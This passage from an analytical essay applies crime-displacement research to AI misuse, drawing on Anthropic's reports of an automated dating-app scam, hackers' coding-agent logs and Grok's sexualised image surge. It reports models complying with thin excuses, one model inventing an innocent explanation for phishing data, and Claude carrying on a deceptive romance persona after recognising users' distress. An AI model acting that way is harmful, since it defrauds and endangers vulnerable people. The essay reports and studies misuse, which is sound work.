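| Money | The extra profit over the next-best scheme | As long as the profit covers the work | A business cost, including frozen payments and lost accounts |
| Ideology | High, and hard to express in money | Long, unless an election or other event sets a deadline | Varies; some want publicity for the act but not for themselves |
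| State tasking | Whatever the employer decides | Long for espionage, short for routine reports | Little fear of prosecution at home, more of exposing the operation |

How much effort a state employee can put into misuse depends heavily on the task. Anthropic found that a Chinese state security bureau was using Claude to write daily briefings on overseas dissidents. Someone who has to deliver a briefing every day can't spend three weeks on a jailbreak, even if the ministry is patient. In a related case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user tried again and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Trying again took very little effort, and the user was presumably paid for the time.

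People who want money often don't much care where it comes from. One suspected member of the ShinyHunters extortion network claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies the same person had broken into and extorted. Another suspected affiliate sold stolen payment cards from a web address that imitated the French national police, which suggests little fear of arrest.

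Account bans are also a weaker threat to some misusers because they don't use their own accounts. The activist who attacked European political parties used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. A developer that cancels a stolen key mainly inconveniences its owner. Ideological misusers also include terrorists who may tolerate almost any delay.

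People with a sexual motive range from very casual to very persistent. Some of the persistent ones use *Adult Requests*, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines how some of the board's users request fake nude pictures and others make them. Requesters need no technical skill and never meet a refusal, as long as one of the makers has a working tool.

In spring 2025, the large deepfake site MrDeepfakes shut down and the US House of Representatives passed a bill against nonconsensual intimate images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compared activity on the 4chan board with a synthetic control, a statistical estimate of how busy the board would have been without these events. The board received on average 3,294 more posts than the estimate. This is suggestive evidence at best, because the p-value was 0.10,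 the lowest that a ranking of ten forums can give, and 4chan had been offline for part of April. But the board's users don't appear to have lost interest.

### The script of an automated romance scam

In a traditional romance scam, a swindler spends weeks winning one person's affection and then asks for money. A Chinese app studio that Anthropic calls GTG-15001 automated the affection and charged for it by the message. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic's investigators found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people on a network of over 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. The crime script runs roughly as follows:

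1. **Obtain access to AI models.** The studio went through resellers in China that supplied a changing stock of accounts. A misuser needs this step only because the later ones use AI.
2. **Build the apps.** Claude helped to write them. A model saves a lot of programming here.
3. **Get the apps into the app stores.** The studio hid their real workings from Apple's and Google's reviewers. A model can write code for this, but the stores decide whether to accept the app.
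4. **Attract users.** People in the United States had to find and install the apps. AI can write advertisements, but writing them is seldom the hard part.
5. **Create attractive profiles.** An image-editing model made the pictures. This used to require stolen photographs or paid models, so AI helps.
6. **Keep people talking.** Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, following a fixed sequence of conversational stages. This is where a model helps most.
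7. **Convince them that somebody is there.** The studio hired real people for live video calls and for following users on social media. It paid them for each call, follow and message, and mixed them into the same feed at a ratio of about one to every three AI personas. Claude couldn't do this step.
8. **Collect the money.** Users ran through an allowance of messages and matches, then bought coins to continue. The apps could send payments to outside processors. The bottleneck here is access to the payment system.

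The sixth step would have been extremely expensive without AI. Claude sent about 169,000 messages a day. If a paid typist could send 60 an hour for eight hours, the studio would have needed about 350 typists working every day. Even at that volume, each user received no more than 94 messages on average over the fortnight, which isn't much attention. The scheme depended on small payments from many people, and human typists might easily have cost more than the users were paying.

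But once messages are this cheap, making them cheaper won't bring in much more money. The studio needs more people to install the apps, more workers to appear on video, and a payment processor that doesn't cut it off, so these are better places for an obstacle. Real-time video generation could eventually replace the workers, and then the seventh step would no longer be a bottleneck either.

Trained refusals had almost no effect in this case, and making jailbreaks harder probably wouldn't have helped. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, but carried on.

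A developer can more easily notice such a scheme by looking across accounts, since thousands of similar romantic personas with the same instructions are much more suspicious than one. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies. The studio was already using another company's small model to suggest replies for its human workers, and it might have been able to run the personas on a similar model, perhaps with duller conversation. So although AI provided enormous uplift over human typists, Claude may have provided much less over the best substitute.

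### What misusers type

Unlike the dating-app studio, which planned its operation carefully, many hackers hardly plan at all, judging by their prompts. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor keep a record of the user's requests on the user's computer. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, published an analysis of many such records in August 2026. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed these records online, and most came from closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service.

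Cisco Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most people claimed that they had permission or owned the system, and the model usually complied. In one case, the operator of a bulk-mail business wanted to write to tens of millions of people under the name of a defunct social network. When the model called the plan "phishing-adjacent", the operator replied that the recipients were former members. The database names contradicted this, but the model accepted it without evidence and made up an innocent explanation for the names.

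Refusals often came too late to matter. One person understood little about programming but seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and asked for software to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The model wrote it and began to resist only when the person kept asking for changes. A Spanish speaker who wanted to break into apps on the messaging service Telegram met resistance early. After spending a lot of time trying to persuade the model, this person switched to an uncensored one that did the work promptly. The resulting agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users.

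Prior skill made a big difference to what people achieved once the model agreed to help. The bulk-mail operator knew a lot about sending email but left the programming to AI. Throughout the recorded period, the system failed a check that email providers use to verify senders, and Gmail began to restrict its messages. A junior security tester had an AI agent try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked. At the other extreme, the operators of a framework called Hephaestus ran whole break-ins unattended and compromised several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

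When a misuser gets help with one sentence, the log shows only the minimum effort they would have made. They might have tried harder if refused, just as a burglar who walks in through an open door might have broken a lock. We therefore can't conclude from such logs that most misusers won't try very hard. People who met real resistance are better evidence, and both the television owner and the Telegram hacker persisted for a long time.

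### Why forum users complain more

These logs seem to conflict with complaints that Hughes and colleagues found on cybercrime forums, where users said jailbreaks were scarce and soon stopped working. Differences in task, date or sample could explain this.

Whether a model accepts a misuser's excuse probably depends a good deal on the task. Security professionals routinely attack their own employers' systems, so a claim of permission is plausible, and a model that always rejected it would be useless to them. Nobody has an equally good excuse for requesting a page that steals passwords. The security tester's agent declined to make one, although it had accepted "my own server" as a reason to test passwords. Anthropic describes a similar contrast with an Iranian misuser. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did worse when the same person's work looked like ordinary web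 development.

Forum users also typically ask for more than a hacker with one job to finish, who needs an excuse to work only once. They want a jailbreak that works on any request and that other people can reuse, but developers can find and block a jailbreak that becomes popular.

The difference in dates explains less, because the forum complaints began in late 2024 and were still appearing in July 2026, only weeks before Cisco Talos published its analysis. Dates may still matter indirectly, because many of the early complaints were about chatbots, while the logs come from coding agents, which forum users didn't adopt on a large scale until January 2026.

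The samples differ in ways that would produce this disagreement even if everyone had the same experience. People post on forums when something doesn't work, and someone who gets what they want from a model has no reason to ask for a jailbreak. Cisco Talos collected logs from people who had installed a coding agent and left behind enough malicious material to attract attention, so a person who gave up after two refusals was unlikely to be included. Cisco Talos also doesn't give the number of logs, so "most" could mean most of thirty people or of three thousand.

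Differences in task and sample seem to explain most of the conflict. The logs also contain some of the friction that forum users complain about, including hours of argument and a forced change of model.

### What happened when undressing people became easy

Opportunity theories predict that making a crime easier will produce more of it, even if nobody's desires change. An accidental test came in early 2026 with Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has a public account on the social network X, which xAI's sister company runs. Users could reply to anyone's photograph and ask the account to alter it, and the account would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to undress women in photographs.

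Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported in the *New York Times* that the account posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before 31 December 2025 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. They ran 525,000 of the later images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

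The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gives a higher estimate of about 3 million sexualised images, or 65 per cent of 4.6 million. It uses a random sample of 20,000 images, covers two more days, and includes men and children. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of apparent children, which implies about 23,000 in total. The researchers counted images of anyone in swimwear as sexualised and didn't look at the prompts, so they couldn't tell how many of the people pictured had consented. The Guardian reported on a smaller sample of about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters of which were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. Users were coaching one another in public, apparently with little fear of the consequences.

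X restricted the account's image features to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and on 14 January it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues report that the first restriction significantly reduced the number of images. The best later estimate is of the share of images showing people in minimal attire, not the number. AI Forensics found that this share was 53 per cent among about 20,000 images from around the New Year (*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, 2026) and below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). If the total number of images only halved over the same period, the number showing people in minimal attire fell by about 90 per cent.

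This is strong evidence that such images became much rarer on the public account, but much weaker evidence about which restriction was responsible. The fall was already visible by the day X announced the block on revealing clothes, and Matthews (2026) found that free users could still edit pictures a day later. A subscription costs money but also requires payment details, and DW, the German broadcaster, reports that xAI wanted to deter anonymous abuse. Several governments had also opened investigations by then, and users may have been losing interest in the joke.

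The figures also leave out everything people did in private. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's app and website, where AI Forensics could still produce far more explicit pictures. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) records that xAI had no reliable way to estimate how many harmful images people made there. Some users surely moved from the public account to the private service, but nobody knows how many. The counts also don't show how many people were involved, since one person can request hundreds of pictures.

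Greater ease does not fully explain the surge. The Center for Countering Digital Hate links it to a new button for editing images with one click. But according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, the button appeared on 23 or 24 December and sent people to Grok's website. Grok's public account had been able to edit pictures on request since about April 2025, so requesting an edit by replying to a photograph took about the same effort in November as in January.

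An easy method had been available for months, but it took publicity at the end of December to turn it into millions of images. The button made the feature visible, and on 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Users then saw thousands of others doing the same thing, apparently with the approval of the platform's owner. Cornish and Clarke would recognise both a blatant opportunity and a ready-made excuse.

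Comparing Grok with other services isolates the effect of ease somewhat better, because they serve the same desires. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour from the Grok account over one day in early January. The other leading websites produced 79 an hour combined, according to TechSpot. Even if 79 were the average for each of five sites, Grok would have produced about 17 times as many as all five together. Grok was free, needed no setup and came with an audience, and most of its users seem very unlikely to have sought out a specialist site otherwise.

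A more determined group remained after the restrictions. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) described a *Wired* investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, while guides to getting round the limits circulated openly. Someone who reads a guide in order to undress a stranger has already put in more effort than most of the people who joined in at New Year. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September that Grok was still generating banned content.

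## When crime is made harder offline, how much of it moves elsewhere?

X's restrictions sharply reduced the number of sexualised images on Grok's public account, but nobody knows how many people kept making them elsewhere. Criminologists have asked similar questions about burglars, car thieves and drug dealers since the 1970s. They usually find that some crime moves but that prevention still reduces crime overall. However, they are much better at detecting when burglars move to the next street than when they switch to fraud.

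### Is there a fixed amount of crime?

On the "hydraulic" view, the amount of crime is roughly fixed, so a better lock on one house just moves the burglary to another.

The criminologist Nick Tilley asks what would happen if everybody removed all their locks, alarms and guards overnight. Almost anyone would expect crime to rise, so the amount of crime can't be fixed, and existing security must be preventing some of it. This is a good reply to the claim that all blocked crime moves elsewhere. But we can't infer much from it about a single new measure, since a burglar who meets a new lock on one house may still have thousands of easier houses to choose from.

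On the rational choice view, whether offenders move depends on the effort, risk and reward of the alternatives. Suppose a corner shop installs security tags, and the next easy shop is an hour away by bus. A teenager who used to steal £30 worth of goods for fun will probably stop, but somebody who needs £30 for heroin that day will probably take the bus and steal from the other shop.

In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, 43 per cent of burglars said they would look for another opportunity when something prevented a burglary. Some took the failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day, though they may well have tried again the next night.

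### Domestic gas and suicide in Britain

The best-known evidence that displacement is not inevitable concerns suicide rather than crime. During the 1960s and early 1970s, British gas suppliers gradually removed carbon monoxide from domestic gas. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that annual suicides in England and Wales fell 35 per cent, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides in most other European countries continued to rise. Domestic gas accounted for 40 per cent of the suicides in 1963 and almost none in 1975.

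These figures give a rough idea of how many people switched to another method. In 1963 about 2,290 people killed themselves with gas and 3,430 by other methods. In 1975 nearly all of the 3,693 suicides were by other methods, about 260 more than by those methods in 1963. Even if all 260 people would otherwise have used gas, deaths by other methods replaced only about 11 per cent of the gas suicides.

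The calculation assumes that suicides by other methods would otherwise have stayed level. More people switched than the calculation suggests if those suicides would have fallen, and fewer did if they would have risen. In *The coal gas story*, Kreitman (1976) found that gas suicides fell in every age group and both sexes as the carbon monoxide content of the gas fell. But suicides by other methods generally increased, markedly so in some groups, which is consistent with displacement.

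Unemployment could also explain that increase. Kreitman and Platt's *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain* found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicide by other methods from 1955 to 1980. This isn't strong evidence of a causal link, because any two things that rise over the same period will be correlated. Kreitman and Platt thought the relationship was probably complex and largely indirect.

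Suicide seemed to fall less in Scotland and the Netherlands, which had also made their gas safer. Clarke and Mayhew concluded in *Crime as Opportunity* that suicides by other methods had happened to rise there at the same time, hiding the benefit. They may be right, but national totals can't easily distinguish a coincidental rise from displacement.

Clarke and Mayhew argue that if removing an opportunity can prevent an act as strongly motivated as suicide, it can prevent crime too. The English figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that strong feelings guarantee displacement. But many suicidal crises pass, so a delay may save someone's life, whereas a fraudster who wants money today will still want it next month. The gas case is therefore a better guide to misusers who act in a moment of anger than to those who run a criminal business.

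### Steering locks and immobilisers

Thieves who want money or a car can usually find another car nearby if one is hard to steal. In the early 1970s, Britain required steering locks on new cars only. Home Office researchers found that thieves then stole fewer new cars but more older ones. West Germany had required the locks on all cars, old and new, in the early 1960s, and car theft there fell substantially.

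The electronic immobiliser, which stops an engine from starting without the right key, provided a better test. The European Union made it compulsory for new cars from 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used Dutch data from 1995 to 2008 to compare thefts of cars built in different years. It estimated that the device halved the average risk of theft, after allowing for extra thefts of cars without one.

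The regulation largely decided which cars had an immobiliser, so the study avoids a common problem in research on security devices. Owners who choose to buy an immobiliser may be unusually careful, or may live where thieves are especially active, so they aren't comparable with other owners.

According to a summary by Russell Webster, Home Office researchers compared countries that had adopted car immobilisers at different speeds. They found that the devices had a limited effect on car crime at first because thieves switched to older, unprotected cars, but theft fell steeply once most cars had them.

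How much crime immobilisers displace depends partly on how many cars have them. If one car in ten has an immobiliser, a thief trying cars at random needs only 1.1 tries on average to find one without it. If nine in ten have one, the thief needs ten tries on average, and the unprotected car will probably be old and not worth much. Researchers evaluating immobilisers in their first year might therefore conclude that they merely displace crime, while those evaluating the same device ten years later would find it a great success.

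### The Jersey City experiment

Most researchers have looked for displacement as an afterthought, using whatever crime figures the police had collected. *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, 2010) describes what the research team believed was the first study to treat displacement as its main outcome. The team chose two places in Jersey City, New Jersey, one with a lot of drug dealing and violence and the other a centre of street prostitution.

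Police concentrated on these two places and left the surrounding blocks, known as catchment areas, with their normal level of policing. Researchers made more than 6,000 observations of street life, each lasting 20 minutes, in the target and catchment areas, so they didn't have to rely on arrests, which can rise just because more police are around to make them. They also interviewed offenders and spent time observing them.

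*Does crime just move around the corner?* (2006) found that crime did not simply move to the neighbouring blocks, and that the most likely outcome was that those blocks improved too. Offenders gave practical reasons for staying put, including the danger of working in an area that other offenders seemed to control. In an earlier study of a crackdown in London, women who sold sex on the street similarly said that the obvious alternative area was too far away to be worth the effort.

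The experiment gives convincing evidence about whether crime moves immediately to nearby streets. But it covered only two places in one city, and both drug dealing and prostitution depend on customers knowing where to go. A burglar doesn't need regular customers and can probably move more easily.

### What the reviews found

Reviewers have looked for an overall pattern by counting how often studies found displacement. *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, summarises two early reviews. In 1993 John Eck reviewed 33 studies and found little or no displacement in 91 per cent of them. A year later, Hesseling reviewed 55 studies and found no displacement in 40 per cent, including six that reported a diffusion of benefits.

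These figures are closer than they look, because Eck grouped studies that found little displacement with those that found none. Hesseling's figure also means that 60 per cent of the studies found some displacement, which defenders of situational prevention mention less often. Catherine Phillips reanalysed published evaluations in 2011, reached a similar figure of 63 per cent, and argued that displacement is very common but not inevitable.

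The 26 per cent figure given earlier comes from a review by Guerette and Kate Bowers. They began with more than 200 evaluations of situational measures, but only 102 included tests for displacement or diffusion. Many of these tested for several kinds, giving 572 tests in total.

| What might change | Tests | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
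| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Researchers often cite this review as evidence that diffusion is at least as common as displacement. That is true of the totals only because they include tests for movement to another place. In the other 300 tests, researchers found displacement 84 times (28 per cent) and diffusion 52 times (17 per cent). They may have looked for these less obvious changes mainly where they already suspected them, so the percentages might not apply to prevention schemes in general.

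The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* also warns against taking the percentages too literally. Two reviewers checked each test for evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, but many of the original studies were too weak to support a confident answer.

Later reviewers concentrated on police operations and combined effect sizes instead of just counting results. *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) did this for the 16 evaluations with enough data and found that diffusion was at least as likely as displacement. Shane Johnson and colleagues found much the same when they updated the evidence on situational measures in 2012, as did a 2014 review of 43 evaluations of schemes covering larger areas.

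The largest of these reviews, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), covers police work at "hot spots", the small places where much of a city's crime occurs. Across its 65 studies, 62 of the 78 tests reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Where researchers also measured crime nearby, it was more likely to fall than to rise. The research organisation 3ie has high confidence in this review but low confidence in the one by Bowers and colleagues.

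These reviews include some of the same studies, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Newer research still neglects displacement. *Police stops to reduce crime* (2023) found that stopping pedestrians reduced crime by 13 per cent in the places where police did it, but only four studies had usable data on whether the crime moved. *Problem-oriented policing for reducing crime and disorder* (2020), a review of police efforts to tackle the causes of specific local problems, found only eight studies with usable data on displacement.

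### Measuring how much crime moved

A count of studies treats a scheme that displaced three burglaries the same as one that displaced 300. To measure the amount, Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, proposed the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ. It compares the change in crime just outside a protected area with the change inside it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, in *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, gives the formula as:

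WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

R is the number of crimes in the response area, where the scheme operates. D is the number in a buffer zone around it, and C is the number in a similar area far enough away to be unaffected. The small letters b and a mean before and after.

Suppose a town fits better locks on one estate. Burglaries fall from 400 to 240 a year on the estate, from 300 to 264 in the buffer zone around it, and from 1,000 to 800 in the comparison area.

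- Change in the response area: 240/800 − 400/1,000 = 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10
- Change in the buffer zone: 264/800 − 300/1,000 = 0.33 − 0.30 = +0.03
- WDQ = 0.03 ÷ −0.10 = −0.3

As long as crime has fallen in the response area relative to the comparison area, a negative quotient suggests displacement and a positive one suggests diffusion. At −1, the extra crime in the buffer zone would cancel out the whole benefit, but here it cancels out 30 per cent of it.

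We can also use these figures to estimate how many burglaries the locks prevented. Burglary fell by 20 per cent in the comparison area, so without the locks we would expect 320 burglaries on the estate and 240 in the buffer zone. The locks therefore prevented 80 burglaries on the estate, but there were 24 more than expected in the buffer zone, leaving a net reduction of 56. A council that looked only at the buffer zone's figures would have seen burglary fall from 300 to 264 and missed the displacement.

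Guerette and Bowers could calculate the quotient for 13 studies. On average, any displacement was smaller than the benefit, and diffusion was slightly more likely than displacement.

The quotient becomes unreliable when the numbers are small. Suppose burglaries fall from 20 to 12 in the response area and from 50 to 40 in the comparison area. If they fall from 15 to 12 in the buffer zone, the quotient is zero. If they fall only to 14, it is −0.5, so two extra burglaries, perhaps by the same person on the same night, would make it look as if half the prevented burglaries had moved to the buffer zone.

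### What the studies can miss

Small numbers vary so much by chance that many studies would fail to detect moderate displacement even if it happened. A finding of "no significant displacement" often means only that the researchers couldn't tell whether crime had moved. Diffusion is hard to detect for the same reason, so this weakness doesn't automatically support the pessimistic view that crime just moves elsewhere.

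Researchers also mostly look for displaced crime nearby. This is reasonable, since most offenders prefer familiar places, but familiar places aren't always close together. Wim Bernasco found that people leaving prison were more likely to offend near their previous homes as well as their current one. If the 24 displaced burglaries in the example had been scattered across a city that has 20,000 a year, the total would have risen by about 0.1 per cent, which is too small to notice.

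Most evaluations are also short, which matters when offenders take time to adapt. In Liverpool, the authorities put gates across the alleys behind terraced houses to keep burglars from reaching the back doors. After a delay, burglars began getting in at the front more often, though total burglary still fell a great deal. An evaluation that ended after a few weeks would probably have missed the change of method, and so would one that counted burglaries without recording how the burglars got in.

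Switches to other types of crime are even harder to detect. Guerette points out that offenders may switch to crimes that victims seldom report or the police seldom detect, such as shoplifting or internet fraud. A burglar who takes up online fraud would disappear from the local burglary figures and probably not appear in any others the researchers checked.

Larger experiments can detect changes that smaller ones miss. In Bogotá, Blattman and colleagues randomly assigned 1,919 streets to extra police patrols, better municipal services such as street lighting, both, or neither. Braga and colleagues report that the patrols displaced more property crime to nearby streets than they prevented on the patrolled streets. The results for violent crime were mixed. This experiment is a reason not to assume that benefits usually spread, although it doesn't outweigh dozens of others and the patrols had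 little direct effect.

### When displacement does less harm

Even total displacement can leave people better off. Barr and Pease (1990) call displacement benign when the new pattern of crime is better than the old one and malign when it is worse. Suppose a scheme prevents 100 burglaries, and the burglars pick 100 pockets instead. If a burglary does £4,000 of harm and a picked pocket £500, the total harm falls from £400,000 to £50,000, although the number of crimes hasn't changed.

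Guerette describes several other ways displacement can be benign. Crime may move from a few repeat victims to a larger number of people who each suffer less, or away from children and the elderly. A drug market may leave a residential street for an industrial estate, where it frightens fewer people. Guerette warns that deliberately moving crime raises ethical problems, since somebody has to decide who should bear it. For example, when immobilisers pushed thieves towards older cars, the thieves presumably took less valuable property, but from owners who could less easily afford to replace it.

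Displacement is most clearly malign when the substitute is more dangerous than the original. When Dutch authorities restricted the chemicals used to make synthetic drugs, producers turned to other chemicals that made the drugs more harmful to users. Counting only seizures of the restricted chemicals might have made the policy look like a success.

### What makes crime more likely to move

Guerette identifies three influences on displacement: how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and how many suitable opportunities remain. These come mainly from theory and few researchers have tested them formally, but they fit most of the cases fairly well.

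The car studies provide the best evidence on how remaining opportunities affect displacement. Thieves switched to unprotected cars when there were many of them and stealing them required no new skills, and theft fell once those cars became scarce. A measure that covers nearly all of the good substitutes can therefore prevent much more crime than one that covers half of them.

Familiarity helps explain why offenders in Jersey City were reluctant to move, since moving meant finding new customers and dealing with hostile competitors. It may also slow displacement. Offenders who have to learn a new method will commit fewer crimes in the meantime, and some will lose interest. Others will learn the method and keep using it, so a drop in crime in the first few months may not last.

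Motivation is harder to judge because researchers rarely measure it directly. Offenders who want money or are addicted to drugs should be more likely to move than those who act in anger or take an easy opportunity. Comparing different crimes within the same police operation offers some support for this. After a crackdown on one violent corridor in Newark, New Jersey, overall violence fell in the surrounding blocks and at other times of day, but robbery rose in both cases. In nearby Camden, vehicle crime seemed to move, while violence, burglary and drug crime fell in the surrounding area.

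There are exceptions. Burglary is usually committed for money too, but it didn't move in Camden. In Mesa, Arizona, where police patrolled for stolen cars, Braga and colleagues report signs that disorder and crimes against people moved to adjacent roads. Some of these results may be due to chance, since researchers who test many types of crime in many places will find a few apparent movements even if no crime has moved.

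In these studies, the obstacles that kept offenders from moving were mostly physical or social, such as a long journey, an unfamiliar neighbourhood or a rival dealer on the corner. Someone who switches from one AI model to another faces none of these. We therefore can't assume that displacement will be as low for AI misuse as it is offline, even where misusers have much the same motives as offline offenders.

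## Does crime move more easily online?

Offenders should be able to move more easily online, where distance hardly matters. Criminals can also copy software for free, so thousands of people may soon use a method that one person worked out. Those who lack the skill for a crime can pay somebody else to do the difficult part. Ife and colleagues describe how malware, once the work of a few skilled people who wanted notoriety, became a large business in which criminals regularly trade services.

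But crime still takes some effort to move, even online. A customer who loses a criminal supplier has to find another, judge whether the new one might be a swindler or a police officer, and find a way to pay. The best evidence on how much these obstacles matter comes from websites that sell denial-of-service attacks.

### Police action against attack services

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called "booters" sell these attacks by subscription, from a few dollars a month, to people with almost no technical skill. Many customers seem to be teenagers, who use the attacks to disconnect opponents from online games or disrupt school exams.

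In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) measured the effects of police action with data from decoy computers, which attackers mistake for ones they can exploit. The decoys record attacks around the world, so the total still includes attacks by customers who switch booters. This is a big advantage over the offline studies, which mostly looked for displaced crime in nearby streets. The researchers used the long-term trend and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, then looked for periods with far fewer.

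*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two later waves of seizures, using similar methods and several more data sources. The table combines the results.

| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Where activity went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | A new forum and scattered chat channels |
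| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Other booters, including new ones |
| FBI seizes 15 booter addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Mostly one large surviving booter |
| Police seize 49 addresses, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most | Many small new booters |
| Police seize 13 addresses, May 2023 | No clear fall | None | The same booters at new addresses |

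A 32 per cent fall in attacks for ten weeks prevents about three weeks' worth of attacks at the normal rate. That is worthwhile, but it's only about 6 per cent of a year's attacks.

The suppliers recovered quickly. Police seized 48 booters in December 2022, and 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. Police seized 11 the following May, and all of them came back, typically in less than two days. Some operators prepare for seizures. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) describes a booter that had registered a spare address six months before the FBI seized its main one. Three days after the seizure, the spare address was among the world's million most popular websites.

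Customers were slower to follow. The booters that returned after the first wave had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before. Three-quarters of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites visited only one of them. Perhaps most customers didn't know of another booter, although some could have gone straight to one the police had missed.

Even so, the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. The same customers may have found new suppliers, or new customers may have replaced the old ones. Which of these happened matters for a theory of displacement but makes little difference to the victims.

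Some booters also changed their methods. From March 2019 the number of attacks on the decoys levelled off, while the totals that booters published on their own websites kept rising. Collier and colleagues think that booters were turning to networks of hijacked computers, which the decoys don't detect. Traffic from such networks can look like ordinary visits, which makes it harder to filter out, so this displacement may have been malign. Both studies counted attacks but did not measure the harm they caused.

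The percentages in the table are less certain than they look. Collier and colleagues identified the unusual dips before matching them to events, which makes it easier to mistake a coincidence for an effect. But differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After Dutch police led the action against Webstresser, attacks on American and German targets fell by about a quarter, while attacks on Dutch targets more than doubled, presumably in revenge. Vu and colleagues note that attacks often decline around Christmas, and they treat their estimate for December 2022 as an upper limit.

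Companies have disrupted booters too. Collier and colleagues cite research on PayPal's closure of accounts linked to booters. At vDOS, a large booter, only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Some of the others may have gone to a competitor, and vDOS probably remained profitable. But many customers apparently weren't willing to learn a new way to pay for the same service.

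### Drug markets and chip cards

People reach dark-web drug markets, which are websites, through software that hides their identity, and dealers usually send the drugs by post. Collier and colleagues summarise a study by David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni of Operation Onymous, an international police operation against these markets. The number of active dealers fell for about two months, and drug consumption fell less. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found no long-term effect on the trade. Buyers could have gone back to street dealers in the meantime, so even the temporary fall may overstate the reduction in harm.

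When police closed another market, AlphaBay, many of its users moved to a rival called Hansa, not knowing that the Dutch police were monitoring it. The police had expected this displacement and used it to collect intelligence. The tactic only works when police can guess where users will go, and it probably makes users more cautious the next time.

Publicity about sentences can even help online drug markets. Collier and colleagues cite research by Isak Ladegaard that found higher revenue on these markets after high-profile sentences. Some readers may first learn from news of a dealer's conviction that they can buy drugs online. Reports of booter operators' sentences had no consistent effect on attacks, though they sometimes coincided with a brief drop.

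Card fraud is the standard example of crime that moved onto the internet. Chips are harder to copy than magnetic stripes, so counterfeit cards became much less useful in British shops after banks introduced chip and PIN in the mid-2000s. The chip gives no protection when a buyer only types in the card number, and fraud on remote purchases rose sharply over the same years. Fraudsters also used copied cards in countries where shops still relied on the stripe. Total card fraud in Britain soon exceeded its earlier level, then fell for several years.

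Some of the rise in remote fraud would have happened even without chip cards, because online shopping was growing fast. If online fraud and online spending both double, each purchase is no riskier than before, and the extra fraud need not involve anyone who used to copy cards. But chip cards didn't protect remote purchases, which were a large and growing target, much as early steering locks left thieves plenty of older cars to steal.

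### Search advertisements and warning messages

Police can also try to discourage people before they buy an attack. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for advertisements that appeared when young people in the UK searched Google for booters. The advertisements warned that denial-of-service attacks were illegal, and cost only a few thousand pounds.

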